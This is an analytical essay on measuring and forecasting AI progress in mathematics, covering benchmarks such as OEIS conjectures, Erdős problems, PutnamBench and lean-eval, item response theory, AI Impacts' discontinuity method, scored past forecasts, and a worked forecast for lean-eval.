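In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) used a simple agent that could run programs, edit files and check its remaining budget. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492, or 30%. That is a gain of 1.5 in log-odds over the earlier agent, with a model released only about three months after that agent's main model. Solutions cost about $10 on average in both cases, so a larger budget does not explain the gain. But Adamczewski changed both the agent and the model, and we can't tell from these runs how much each contributed.

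Claude Fable 5 later resolved 44% of a random sample of 100 of the conjectures, with a spending limit of $200. Success rates rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, so quadrupling the budget would account for about six of the 14 points gained since the earlier result of 30%. With the same budget, Claude Fable 5 was only a few points ahead of the previous generation of models.

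These conjectures are probably easier than most open problems that mathematicians care about. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model choose 500 of 2,649 conjectures, and told it to leave out famous problems and pick good candidates for automated proof. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the final set. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia lists no links or references about the sequence. Many may have been open mainly because nobody had spent much time on them.

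Adamczewski and Bloom made the opposite choice for FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom picked the 68 conjectures that seemed to him the hardest and most interesting of those still open in August 2026. Each would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. The researchers gave five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300. GPT-6 Astra resolved two (3%), and the other four models resolved none, including Claude Fable 5, which resolved 44% of the OEIS sample. The share of open problems that AI can solve therefore depends on which problems are chosen, even for one model and a similar budget.

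Repeated runs suggest that the difference of two problems out of 68 is not due to chance, though a difference that small easily could be. GPT-6 Astra resolved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four. With larger budgets, it resolved three more in at least one attempt each. Reaching a total of five cost more than $220,000 in computing, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

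One of the three is probably the oldest open Erdős problem, from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which different selections always have different sums. Powers of two, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property. So does {3, 5, 6, 7}, which also has four numbers but a slightly smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by constructing sets whose largest number is an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ. The cheaper of its two successful attempts cost $405, which was too much for the result to count toward the benchmark score.

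Bloom could choose only from problems that were still open. AI systems had already solved some of the most prominent Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, so these are not among the 68. The list is a fair test for future models, but its low scores understate AI's earlier progress on the Erdős problems.

Some lists also include problems that no system can solve. *About FrontierMath* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a separate benchmark of open problems, sorted by significance, in which a system must produce an object, such as a graph, that a program can check. Epoch AI estimates that for 10 to 40% of these problems no such object exists, so the highest possible score is between 60% and 90%.

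### Famous problems

In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, Terence Tao criticised the evidence from open problems because "successes are announced and failures are not". OpenAI's October release was better in this respect because it included an approximate number of attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 major open problems, or 9%, and fully solved 63% of those 372, or about 6% of all the problems posed. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%. Because a success rate depends on which problems a company includes, the lower figure does not mean that the model had become worse.

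The results cover 90 of the "top 500" open problems, or 18%, twice the rate for the whole set. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance rather than difficulty, using language models to compare them in pairs. A problem can be central to its field and still have a solution that combines known methods in a way nobody had tried.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, so its list does not depend on what an AI company chose to try. It found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. The resolved problems include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with internal Claude models in November.

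Only a minority of AI's results were counterexamples, which can be easier to search for than proofs. According to djbinder, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in the October release, with 78 of 372 results (21%).

The 32% figure is not a success rate for ordinary research. Only problems with a recognised name can rank high by mentions, and most lemmas that mathematicians need have no such name. Companies also put more effort into famous problems because they gain more from solving them. The list counts a problem as resolved regardless of what the solution cost, and some solutions came from models that the public could not use. FrontierMath Erdős allowed one attempt at $300, which helps to explain why its best score was 3%.

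Epoch AI's *AI in math* also covers everyday mathematical work. It found that authors acknowledged using AI in 4% of new mathematics preprints in April 2026 and 25% in August, and credited it with a substantial contribution to the research in 6% of the August preprints. These percentages cover papers on every topic, so nobody selected the papers to suit AI. They depend on what authors disclose, though, and some of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to admit using AI. Even so, 6% is a lot for a technology that had solved its first few Erdős problems in January.

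### Timing relative to the Lean benchmarks

The olympiad results came before scores rose on PutnamBench. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned their 28 points in July 2024, the same month Tsoukalas announced that the methods tried on PutnamBench had solved one of 640 problems. Google DeepMind's systems were private and ran for up to three days, whereas the methods in Tsoukalas's test included GPT-4o with ten attempts. Someone who followed only the benchmark's leaderboard in 2024 would have underestimated the best systems. By the Putnam exam of December 2025, exam results and benchmark scores agreed.

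Most of the progress on open problems came after PutnamBench was almost solved, starting about five months later. PutnamBench stood at 99.4% on 6 January 2026, when AI systems were solving their first few Erdős problems, most of them minor. Results on the OEIS conjectures rose from 9% to 30% between May and August, and the 32 famous problems were solved between June and December.

A forecaster in January 2026 could reasonably have taken the benchmark as a sign that research problems would be next, but could not have used it to predict when, because its score could rise by only four more problems, whatever happened in research. The OEIS conjectures could still show progress, but the first results on them did not appear until May. Epoch AI announced its own benchmark of unsolved problems only on 27 January, and First Proof's pilot round in February had no official scores.

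## Why the same progress can look steady or sudden

The best score on PutnamBench rose from 7% to 95% during 2025, while the share of TPTP problems solved by at least one prover rose by less than two percentage points in almost eight years. Lean provers improved quickly, but the contrast also depends on how widely difficulty varies within each test. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, separates these two effects.

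### Ability and difficulty

The model gives each system an ability a and each problem a difficulty d, in the same units. The probability that the system solves the problem is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d))).

A system whose ability equals a problem's difficulty solves it half the time. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%.

Suppose ability rises by one unit a year, from −2 to 2, and the same systems take two tests. Every problem on the first test has difficulty 0. The difficulties on the second are spread evenly from −10 to 10.

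| Year | Ability | Score, equal difficulty | Score, spread difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 45% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 55% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 60% |

On the first test, all the problems become solvable at about the same time, so the score rises suddenly. On the second, each unit of ability makes another twentieth of the problems solvable, and the score rises by five points a year.

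Progress looks most sudden when it is measured by a single problem, because the problem's status changes only once, from unsolved to solved. The Robbins problem, for example, stayed open for about sixty years until the prover EQP solved it in 1996, and its status before then did not show how close earlier systems had come.

The spread in problem difficulty still affects the trend when scores are converted to log-odds. Log-odds rise by exactly 1 a year on the equal-difficulty test, the same as ability, but by only 0.2 a year on the spread test.

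This weakens the earlier comparison between PutnamBench and the Mizar library. Even after a generous allowance for larger budgets, log-odds rose about 15 times as fast on PutnamBench. If the Putnam problems were all equally difficult, the difficulty of the Mizar theorems would need to be spread over about 60 units for this effect alone to explain the difference. That spread is very wide but not absurd, because classical provers usually solve a problem quickly or not at all, as we would expect if most problems were far below or far above their ability. Lean provers probably did improve faster, but we can't determine by how much from these two series.

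### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, measures the size of a jump in years. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the group calculates how long the gain would have taken at the earlier rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. For example, if a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, the gain equals 100 years of earlier progress, so the jump is 95 years. The group calls a jump of at least 10 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large.

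The arithmetic problems in TPTP are a good test of this measure. Vampire 4.0.5, which had the SMT solver Z3 built in, entered the record in 2016. In that release, the number of arithmetic problems solved rose from 915 to 1,009 out of 1,087. The provers CVC4 and Princess also did well, so the gain was not all due to Vampire. The 94 additional problems equal a fifth of the whole library's net gain between 2015 and 2023, but they raised the share of the library solved by only 0.4 percentage points.

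The assessment has no data on this class from before 2015, but the later rate can stand in for the earlier one. Provers gained only 13 more arithmetic problems in the next seven years, and at that rate 94 problems would take about 50 years. The later rate was low partly because only 78 problems were left to solve. On a log-odds scale, which allows for this, the gain still equals about 30 years of progress, a moderate jump for people who need arithmetic. The library as a whole gained about 62 problems a year, so the same 94 problems equal only a year and a half of its progress and were hardly noticeable to anyone who followed the total.

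The measure also depends on which curve the forecaster extends. Suppose the equal-difficulty test had started three years earlier, at ability −5. The score would have risen from 0.7% to 27% in four years, or 6.6 points a year, and then by 23 points to 50% in the fifth year. By the AI Impacts method, that is a jump of two and a half years, even though ability rose at a constant rate. An exponential curve through 0.7% and 27% would reach 68% in the fifth year, so the same 50% would look like a slowdown.

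Real data have the same problem. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020), the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships has eleven moderate jumps between 1637 and 1876 if the earlier trend is linear or exponential, but none if it is a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than an exponential. The choice of quantity matters too. Nuclear weapons raised energy per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but the group found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

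AI Impacts studied 38 trends and found at least one large jump that clearly broke with an established trend in 12 of them. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so a third is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. In the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, they found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Chess ratings measure ability on a scale where the difference between two players predicts who will win, so they avoid the distortion that test scores cause. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, also represented less than ten years of progress, although the researchers had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

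### One scale for many tests

The abilities above are invented, but researchers can estimate real ones if enough systems take overlapping sets of tests. Suppose that model A scores 88% on test 1 and 27% on test 2. Test 1 is 2 units below A's ability and test 2 is 1 unit above it, so test 2 is 3 units harder than test 1. Model B has taken only test 2 and scored 50%, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. That puts B 3 units above test 1, where we would expect it to score 95%.

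Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 language models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores. They also gave each benchmark a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A benchmark with problems of similar difficulty has a steep slope, and one with varied problems has a shallow slope. A program adjusts all these numbers together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. It does not use release dates, so the method does not build in a steady trend.

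Epoch AI regularly updates its Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that improvement would take two and a half years on WeirdML and less than one year on ARC-AGI.

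### Faster progress since 2024

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting non-reasoning models and another to the reasoning models. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14.

On the day the first reasoning models came out, the second line was 4.7 points above the first. That jump equals about 0.7 years of progress at the earlier rate, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The change in rate mattered more for forecasts. By June 2026, a forecast that extended the first line would have been about 18 points too low. The jump accounts for nearly 5 of those points, and the faster rate accounts for more than 13.

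The change was also hard to recognise at first. One of the first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored 136.6, within the older line's 90% prediction interval of 127 to 138. Three months later, its successor o1 scored 142.7, above the upper limit of 139 for that date. These intervals use some data from after September 2024, so forecasters at the time would have been even less certain.

The newer trend has held since. Extended to mid-September 2026, it predicts a score of about 166, which is what Epoch AI reported for GPT-6 Astra. The index therefore stayed on a straight line while AI systems were settling famous open problems at a record rate, although unreleased models produced some of those results.

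The evidence that progress sped up is fairly strong for mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and tested how well each predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures: the general index, the length of software tasks that models can complete, and a mathematics index built from answers to individual questions. Two separate straight lines predicted best overall, but several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on each measure, so progress may have sped up gradually rather than suddenly.

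The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained them for these conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change of rate hard to detect.

The exact date is less certain. Ho and colleagues used a program to find the point where the trend changed, and the result was April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The rate after that point was 1.95 times the earlier rate. When they tested the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, so they recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

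All of these results assume that one number can describe a model's ability. The assumption has some support, since the capability estimates also predict the length of software tasks that models can complete. But a model can be stronger in one field than another. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. A forecaster interested only in mathematics cannot simply use the mathematics scores, because Epoch AI warns in *Domain-specific ECI* that they are unsuitable for long-term trends.

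The choice of benchmarks could also make progress appear to accelerate. Many benchmarks consist of tasks whose answers a program can check, and developers can easily train models on such tasks. If researchers built more of these benchmarks after 2024, the index may have risen faster than ability in general. The index also ignores how much computing a model uses, so a model that improves by using more computing on each answer looks the same as one with a better method.

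Whether the lines are straight also depends on the model. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This follows from the curve the model assumes rather than from a separate measurement. A different curve could stretch one end of the scale, and the lines would no longer be straight.

### Gradual or sudden

AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether AI progress is gradual or sudden. Paul Christiano, who argued for gradual progress, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued for sudden progress, both gave odds on an AI winning a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. The record of theorem proving contains evidence for both views.

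A total across many classes of problems will be fairly smooth even if every class moves in jumps, as long as they jump at different times. Arithmetic problems are only 4% of the TPTP library, so the total would have risen by just 4 percentage points if provers had gone from solving none of them to solving all of them overnight. Gradualists can point out that totals move smoothly and that jumps occur in narrow classes such as arithmetic, but these could both be true even if every class moved in jumps.

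A better test for sudden progress is whether one advance ever improves results in many problem classes at once. Vampire 4.2 came close in 2017, when it solved 105 previously unsolved problems in two large classes, but those problems make up only 0.4% of the library. This supports the view that progress is gradual.

The AI Index ran SAT solvers from 2016 to 2020 on the 400 problems of the 2020 competition, all on the same computers. The best solvers of 2016 to 2018 performed about equally well, but in 2019 even the median solver beat all the earlier winners. The whole field seems to have improved at once. However, the SAT Museum's results suggest that recent problems can favour recent solvers, so a test on the 2020 problems alone may exaggerate the change.

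Reasoning models also improved on many benchmarks at the same time. The rate of progress changed a lot, even though the initial jump was small. Gradualists are therefore right about this case if they mean that abilities don't leap ahead by many years at once, but wrong if they mean that forecasters could safely extrapolate the old rate.

Their opponents argue that a smooth series can be useless as a warning. Classical provers were improving slowly around 2020, with no sign of a breakthrough, and within a few years language models had overtaken them on olympiad problems and research questions. This is a strong objection to forecasting from the TPTP record, which contains only classical provers and so could not have shown the change.

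Language models themselves need not have improved suddenly. They had already solved 29% of miniF2F in 2021, and their general abilities have followed fairly straight lines since 2023. A new method that improves steadily can still make a forecast badly wrong. Suppose that classical provers have an ability of 2 and gain 0.1 a year, while language models start at −4 and gain 1.5 a year. Language models overtake classical provers after a little over four years. The best available ability never jumps, but from then on it rises 15 times as fast as before.

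Four years after the change of leader, extending the old trend would give a score of 10% on a test with difficulty 5, but language models would score 97%. This progress would look sudden to anyone who had followed only the leader, but gradual to anyone who had followed both kinds of program. The practical disagreement is then about whether forecasters can tell in advance which of the weaker methods to follow.

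### A leading indicator in 2020

In its section on theorem proving, the AI Index report published in March 2021 called machine learning "a potential game-changer" and gave as examples ENIGMA and MaLARea, which use learning to guide classical provers. In the same report, experts named the language model GPT-3 as one of the two most impressive advances of 2020 and expected more progress from models pretrained on large amounts of general data.

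The first clue would have led a forecaster to watch learned guidance, which made classical provers considerably better on Mizar but did not end the slowdown on TPTP. The second clue turned out to be better, but the report did not connect it with theorem proving. Gradualists should concede that choosing between the two was much harder in 2020 than it looks now.

The best leading indicator would have been the success rate of general language models on a fixed set of formal theorems, with a fixed budget per theorem. This series could have started in 2020, because OpenAI tested GPT-f, a language model that wrote proofs in the formal language Metamath, in September of that year.

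The set would have needed easy theorems as well as hard ones. In the earlier example, a system with ability −6 solves 0.2% of the equal-difficulty test, and one two units better solves 1.8%. On 50 problems, both would probably score 0 or 1. On the spread test they would score 20% and 30%, so the improvement would be obvious years before any system solved a hard problem. For this reason, PutnamBench would have been a poor early indicator had it existed then.

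Testing models of several sizes would have shown how scores change with training computing, which a yearly score does not. Ho and colleagues found that in three families of Meta's Llama models, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computing. Ten times as much computing adds about 0.4 units on their scale, or 0.7 years of progress at the recent average rate. If a similar relation had held for formal proofs, forecasters could have estimated future scores from companies' plans for larger models. These estimates would have been rough, because the effect of computing was 1.7 times as large in one family as in another.

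Forecasters would also have had to run classical provers on the same theorems to measure how far the provers were ahead of language models and how fast the gap was closing. Even then, they could have given only a rough date for when language models would take the lead. In the example with two kinds of program, the gap is 6 units and closes by 1.4 units a year. If forecasters knew only that the gap was between 5 and 7 units and was closing by 0.9 to 1.9 units a year, their estimates would range from under three years to almost eight.

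## Past forecasts and a worked new one

To be scored, a forecast needs a specific question, a date, and a probability or median. Few forecasts about mathematical AI have all three, and most that do are about exams or benchmarks for language models. The main one based on data from classical provers comes from Josef Urban, who helped build many of the systems tested on the Mizar library.

### Urban's bet

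In *Josef Urban on Machine Learning and Automated Reasoning* (December 2013), Muehlhauser asked Urban what to expect of the field over the next 20 years. Urban answered that provers that learn to choose their own premises could already prove 40% of the theorems in Mizar and 47% of the roughly 14,000 lemmas in Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres. He predicted that in 20 years they would prove 80% of both. He gave no probability, but in 2014 he turned the prediction into a public bet that comes due in 2034.

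The conditions require provers to run on the same versions of both libraries, so nobody can win by adding easy theorems. Provers must also use the same hardware and the same 420 seconds of computing time per theorem, which rules out gains from faster computers.

The best result on Mizar under roughly these conditions is still the 58.4% from 2021, almost 22 points short. Even that slightly overstates progress, because the 2021 test was a little easier than the 2013 one. The better-known total of 80.7% doesn't count, because it combines runs with no time limit. These figures are easy to confuse. Rute at first remembered Urban as claiming that provers could already solve 80% of Mizar, and Urban wrote back to correct this and to say that anybody could still bet against him.

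On the log-odds scale, 58.4% is 0.34 and 80% is 1.39, so provers need to gain another 1.05 to reach 80%. The table projects forward from the 2021 score at three past rates of progress on Mizar.

| Past rate | Log-odds per year | Reaches 80% in | Score in 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer setting, 2013–2021 | 0.090 | 2033 | 82% |
| Human-chosen premises, 2003–2013 | 0.065 | 2037 | 77% |
| Human-chosen premises, 2013–2024 | 0.107 | 2031 | 85% |

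The first rate is the most relevant because the bet concerns the hammer setting. At that rate, provers would meet the bet's target with only a year to spare. Urban's target required faster progress than provers had made from 2003 to 2013. Continuing at the 2003–2013 rate for 20 years would have taken them from about 40% to 72%. To reach 80%, they needed a rate of 0.088 a year, and from 2013 to 2021 they achieved 0.090.

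The trend alone makes the Mizar half of the bet little better than even, but AI has improved the odds. A large language model could not do much in 420 seconds on a computer from 2013. However, the conditions don't restrict the tools used to write the prover, so developers could use current AI systems to design a better classical one. A reasonable estimate is about an 80% chance that some prover could meet the Mizar target by 2034. Urban's chance of winning is lower, because someone also has to run the test and Flyspeck has to reach 80% too.

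In the same interview, Urban also predicted that within 20 years computers would be able to turn most mathematical textbooks into formal mathematics. This has largely happened in 13 years. GPT-6 Astra completed 82% of the tasks in AutoformBench, most of which come from university course notes. People had written the target statements, so the benchmark tests only part of the work of formalizing a textbook. Most of the advance came from general language models, whereas Urban had expected it to come from translation programs trained on matched informal and formal texts, with strong classical provers filling the gaps.

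Urban also offered a bet about Zermelo's well-ordering theorem, which says that every set can be ordered so that each non-empty subset has a first element. In an email discussion, the logician Harvey Friedman had looked for a way to prove that machine learning of the kind used for chess and Go could not find a proof of the theorem in any realistic time. In *Talk on Formal Verification*, Urban (2016) offered to bet that within 20 years a program on 2016 hardware would prove Mizar's version in a day, given everything earlier in the library. Two days later he called this "just a wild guess", based on what provers could already do on Mizar, how quickly they had improved and which ideas remained to be tried. The bet is open until 2036.

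### Forecasts of exams and research results

Most other forecasts concern tests that people also take. The table lists the main ones with their outcomes.

| Made | Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | Will a computer discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years? | Yes | No |
| 2016 | AI researchers | When will AI match the best Putnam entrants? | Median about 2050 | About December 2025 |
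| 2016 | AI researchers | When will AI routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose them itself? | Median about 2060 | Partly met in 2026 |
| 2021 | Hypermind forecasters | What will be the best score on MATH by 30 June 2022? | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2021–22 | Paul Christiano | Will an AI win olympiad gold by 2025? | 8% | Yes |
| 2021–22 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | The same | Over 16% | Yes |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | The same | 2.3% | Yes |
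| 2022 | Experts in the same tournament | The same | 8.6% | Yes |
| 2025 | Panel of AI experts | Will AI solve, or help greatly to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040? | 60% | Yes, in November 2026 |

The 2016 forecasts come from a survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The Putnam forecast was about 25 years too late. The exact date depends on whether one counts the extra days Axiom's prover needed for the December 2025 exam.

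The question about publishable theorems is harder to score. The 722 papers in OpenAI's October 2026 release meet part of it, and only three have since been retracted, over a sign error, according to the Xena Project. But the survey asked about an AI that also comes up with the theorems, and OpenAI's model worked on problems that people had posed. Even if AI takes another ten years to come up with publishable theorems itself, the median forecast will have been about 24 years too late.

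In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned the forecasting company Hypermind to forecast scores on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. Google's model Minerva scored 50.3% at the end of June 2022, about three years earlier than they expected. The gain in log-odds by that date was 2.6, compared with the 0.7 they had forecast.

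That miss was partly due to timing, because the best published score on any single day depends heavily on when companies publish. Google released Minerva just before the deadline, and until then the best published score was 6.9%. If Google had waited a week, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high, though the forecasters would still have been badly wrong about the following year.

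The odds that Christiano and Yudkowsky gave also depend on details of wording. Christiano gave 8% to an AI winning a gold medal, which happened, and 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, which did not. Under a rule he set in advance, the hardest problem was usually problem 6, but it was problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. AlphaProof solved problem 6 in 2024, but the rule picked problem 3 that year. In 2025 the rule picked problem 6, which both gold-medal systems missed.

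The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2025 expert panel about problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. A 60% chance by 2040, spread evenly over the years, is about 6% a year. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis just over a year later.

Some mathematicians were also surprised in 2026. After First Proof's pilot round in February, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Scientific American that the models had done better than he expected (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). In the organisers' earlier tests, the best public models had proved only two of the ten problems. Systems from OpenAI and Google then solved about eight between them. Litt had not published a numerical forecast, so nobody can score his expectation, but the episode shows that tests of public models can understate what AI can do when companies have stronger unreleased models.

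### The direction of the errors

Every forecast in the table made since 2016 predicted slower progress than occurred. Four of the rows concern the same gold medals, so their errors are closer to one error than to four, which weakens the evidence of a general bias. An event with a probability of 8% should happen about one time in twelve, so a single surprise does not prove that the forecast was unreasonable.

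Earlier forecasts were too optimistic. Simon and Newell expected a computer to prove an important new theorem by 1968, but EQP did not solve the Robbins problem until 1996. In his 2013 interview, Urban said that AI predictions usually come true but often take longer than expected, which fairly summarizes the field's first half-century.

Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest were too optimistic about how well image classifiers would resist small changes designed to fool them. They expected 70% accuracy, and the best system reached 67%. But they underestimated progress on mathematics and general knowledge, where developers could improve results by training larger models on more text. The tendency to underestimate progress therefore seems limited to abilities that improve with scale.

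Formal proof now belongs to the first group. Forecasters should take the recent errors seriously but should not add a fixed correction to every estimate, because someone who, after Minerva, expected the same pace everywhere would have been too optimistic about TPTP.

### Whether proven forecasters did better

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same olympiad question to subject experts and to superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments on politics and economics. The superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%.

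One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For the olympiad the scores are:

- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95
- Christiano: (1 − 0.08)² = 0.85
- Experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84
- Yudkowsky, taking 16%: (1 − 0.16)² = 0.71

An uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Answering 50% every time is still not a good strategy, because it would score badly on the many events that never happen.

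The superforecasters also did worse than the experts on the tournament's other AI questions. Across the olympiad and three language model benchmarks, they gave an average probability of about 10% to what happened, and the experts gave about 25%. Both groups were too cautious. The superforecasters probably did worse because they rely on how often similar things have happened before. This works well for elections and wars, which have long histories, but in 2022 language models had only a short record in mathematics.

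The results on these four related questions suggest that a good general forecasting record is no substitute for knowing the technology, though four questions are too few to conclude that such a record is useless for forecasting AI. The results also give little reason to narrow a forecast's range because the forecaster has done well in other fields.

### The question for lean-eval

The public leaderboard lean-eval is a good subject for a new forecast, because its problems are hard and the best prover had not yet solved them all at the last count. The question is:

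*Of the 304 main problems on lean-eval on 2 September 2026, how many will the best single system have proved by 1 June 2027?*

A proof counts if lean-eval's checker accepts it, whether or not the leaderboard has been updated. If the organisers correct a faulty statement, a proof of the corrected version counts. Problems added after 2 September do not count.

The forecast question also needs to specify a computing budget, because extra computing can change a score as much as a year of progress. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Zibrowius, 2026) describes 100 research-level questions with known answers, written by 49 mathematicians. Five leading models, given one attempt each at every question, left 41 unsolved. Giving three of those models 20 attempts each reduced the number to 16. Two models that think for longer then had three attempts each, which left only 2 unsolved. Within weeks, the share of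 these questions solved by at least one model rose from 59% to 98%, an increase of 3.5 in log-odds.

For lean-eval, the only practical choice is to set no cost limit. Lean's rules for the benchmark count a problem as solved if the checker accepts the proof, whatever it cost, so a forecast with a limit of, say, $200 per problem would have no starting score. A forecast without a limit must allow for companies spending more.

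### The starting score

Axiom Prover led lean-eval on 2 September with 264 problems solved, apparently out of 304. That total is inferred from an unlabelled counter on lean-eval. In June the counter showed 112, which matches the number of main problems then listed in Lean's *Problems*. *Live Lean Triathlon*, by Cao, Qiu and colleagues, gives an earlier count of 60, so the collection has grown quickly.

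With these totals, the best score rose from 45 of 112 (40%) on 1 June to 264 of 304 (87%) three months later. That is a gain of 2.3 in log-odds, equivalent to 9 a year, or about twice the PutnamBench rate. Much of this gain probably came from strong provers entering for the first time, which can happen only once.

On 23 November the leaderboard still showed 264 and 304, probably because it was no longer being updated rather than because progress had stopped. If it was current, the organisers had added no problems in twelve weeks, after adding 192 in the three months before that. They had also moved submissions to a new service on 2 September, the date of the last known change. The forecast therefore treats 264 as the score on 2 September and assumes nothing about progress in the autumn.

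### Faulty problems

Some of the 40 unsolved problems may be impossible to prove because they are false as written. Aleph disproved 15 of the 672 statements in PutnamBench, or 2.2%. At that rate, lean-eval would contain about seven false statements, and at miniF2F's rate of 5.3% it would contain 16. All of them would be among the 40 unsolved problems.

The lower rate is more plausible, because the organisers review each new problem and can revise statements later. If they repair about half of the seven by June 2027, four will still be impossible. The realistic maximum is then 300, and the starting point is 264 of 300, or 1.99 in log-odds.

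### The rate of progress

Scores on the earlier Lean benchmarks rose at very different rates. On miniF2F, the best score rose from 29.2% in 2021 to 95.1% in 2025, or about 1.0 in log-odds a year. On PutnamBench, it rose from 7% to 88% during 2025, a gain of 4.6 in log-odds. Both calculations leave out the last few points, where log-odds are unreliable. The deadline is 272 days, or 0.745 years, after the starting score.

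| Rate used | Log-odds per year | Log-odds on 1 June 2027 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, 2021–2025 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 282 |
| Half the PutnamBench rate | 2.3 | 3.7 | 293 |
| PutnamBench, 2025 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 299 |
| lean-eval, June–September 2026 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 300 |

The best central estimate is half the PutnamBench rate, because the remaining problems are likely to vary more in difficulty than Putnam problems do, and scores rise more slowly on a varied test. In June the catalogue ranged from a short exercise about a differential equation to Fermat's Last Theorem and Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Arnal and colleagues found that success in advanced mathematics depends largely on whether a model can build the definitions and lemmas that Lean's library lacks. For some theorems, a model might have to formalise several books first.

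Some evidence points to a faster rate. The rules now allow solutions to import certain outside libraries, including one on the classification of finite simple groups and one based on the Stacks project, a reference work in algebraic geometry. A prover may therefore be able to use a theory it could not have built itself. General models have also become very good at Lean. Epoch AI describes ProofBench as 100 private problems, mostly at graduate or advanced undergraduate level, with up to 40 turns for each. Vals AI's *ProofBench* reports that four models had solved all of them by 29 October 2026. But lean-eval's organisers chose problems that they hoped would be too hard for such models, so the ProofBench result applies only partly to lean-eval.

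### The interval

Past errors show how wide the range should be. Steinhardt's forecasters missed the MATH score by 1.9 in log-odds over less than a year. On lean-eval, starting from 40% on 1 June 2026 and using half the PutnamBench rate, the present method would have predicted 55% for 2 September. The actual score was 87%, an error of 1.7 in log-odds.

Both errors were underestimates, which might seem to justify a higher median. But the central rate already comes from a period of very fast progress, and the leaderboard gives no sign of any gain since September. It is safer to apply an error of 1.7 in both directions:

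- Low: 3.7 − 1.7 = 2.0, or 88% of 300 problems, which is 264
- High: 3.7 + 1.7 = 5.4, or 99.5% of 304 problems if the organisers repair every faulty statement, which is 302

The median forecast is 293 of 304 problems (96%), with an 80% range from 264 to 302. The chance of a perfect score is perhaps 5%.

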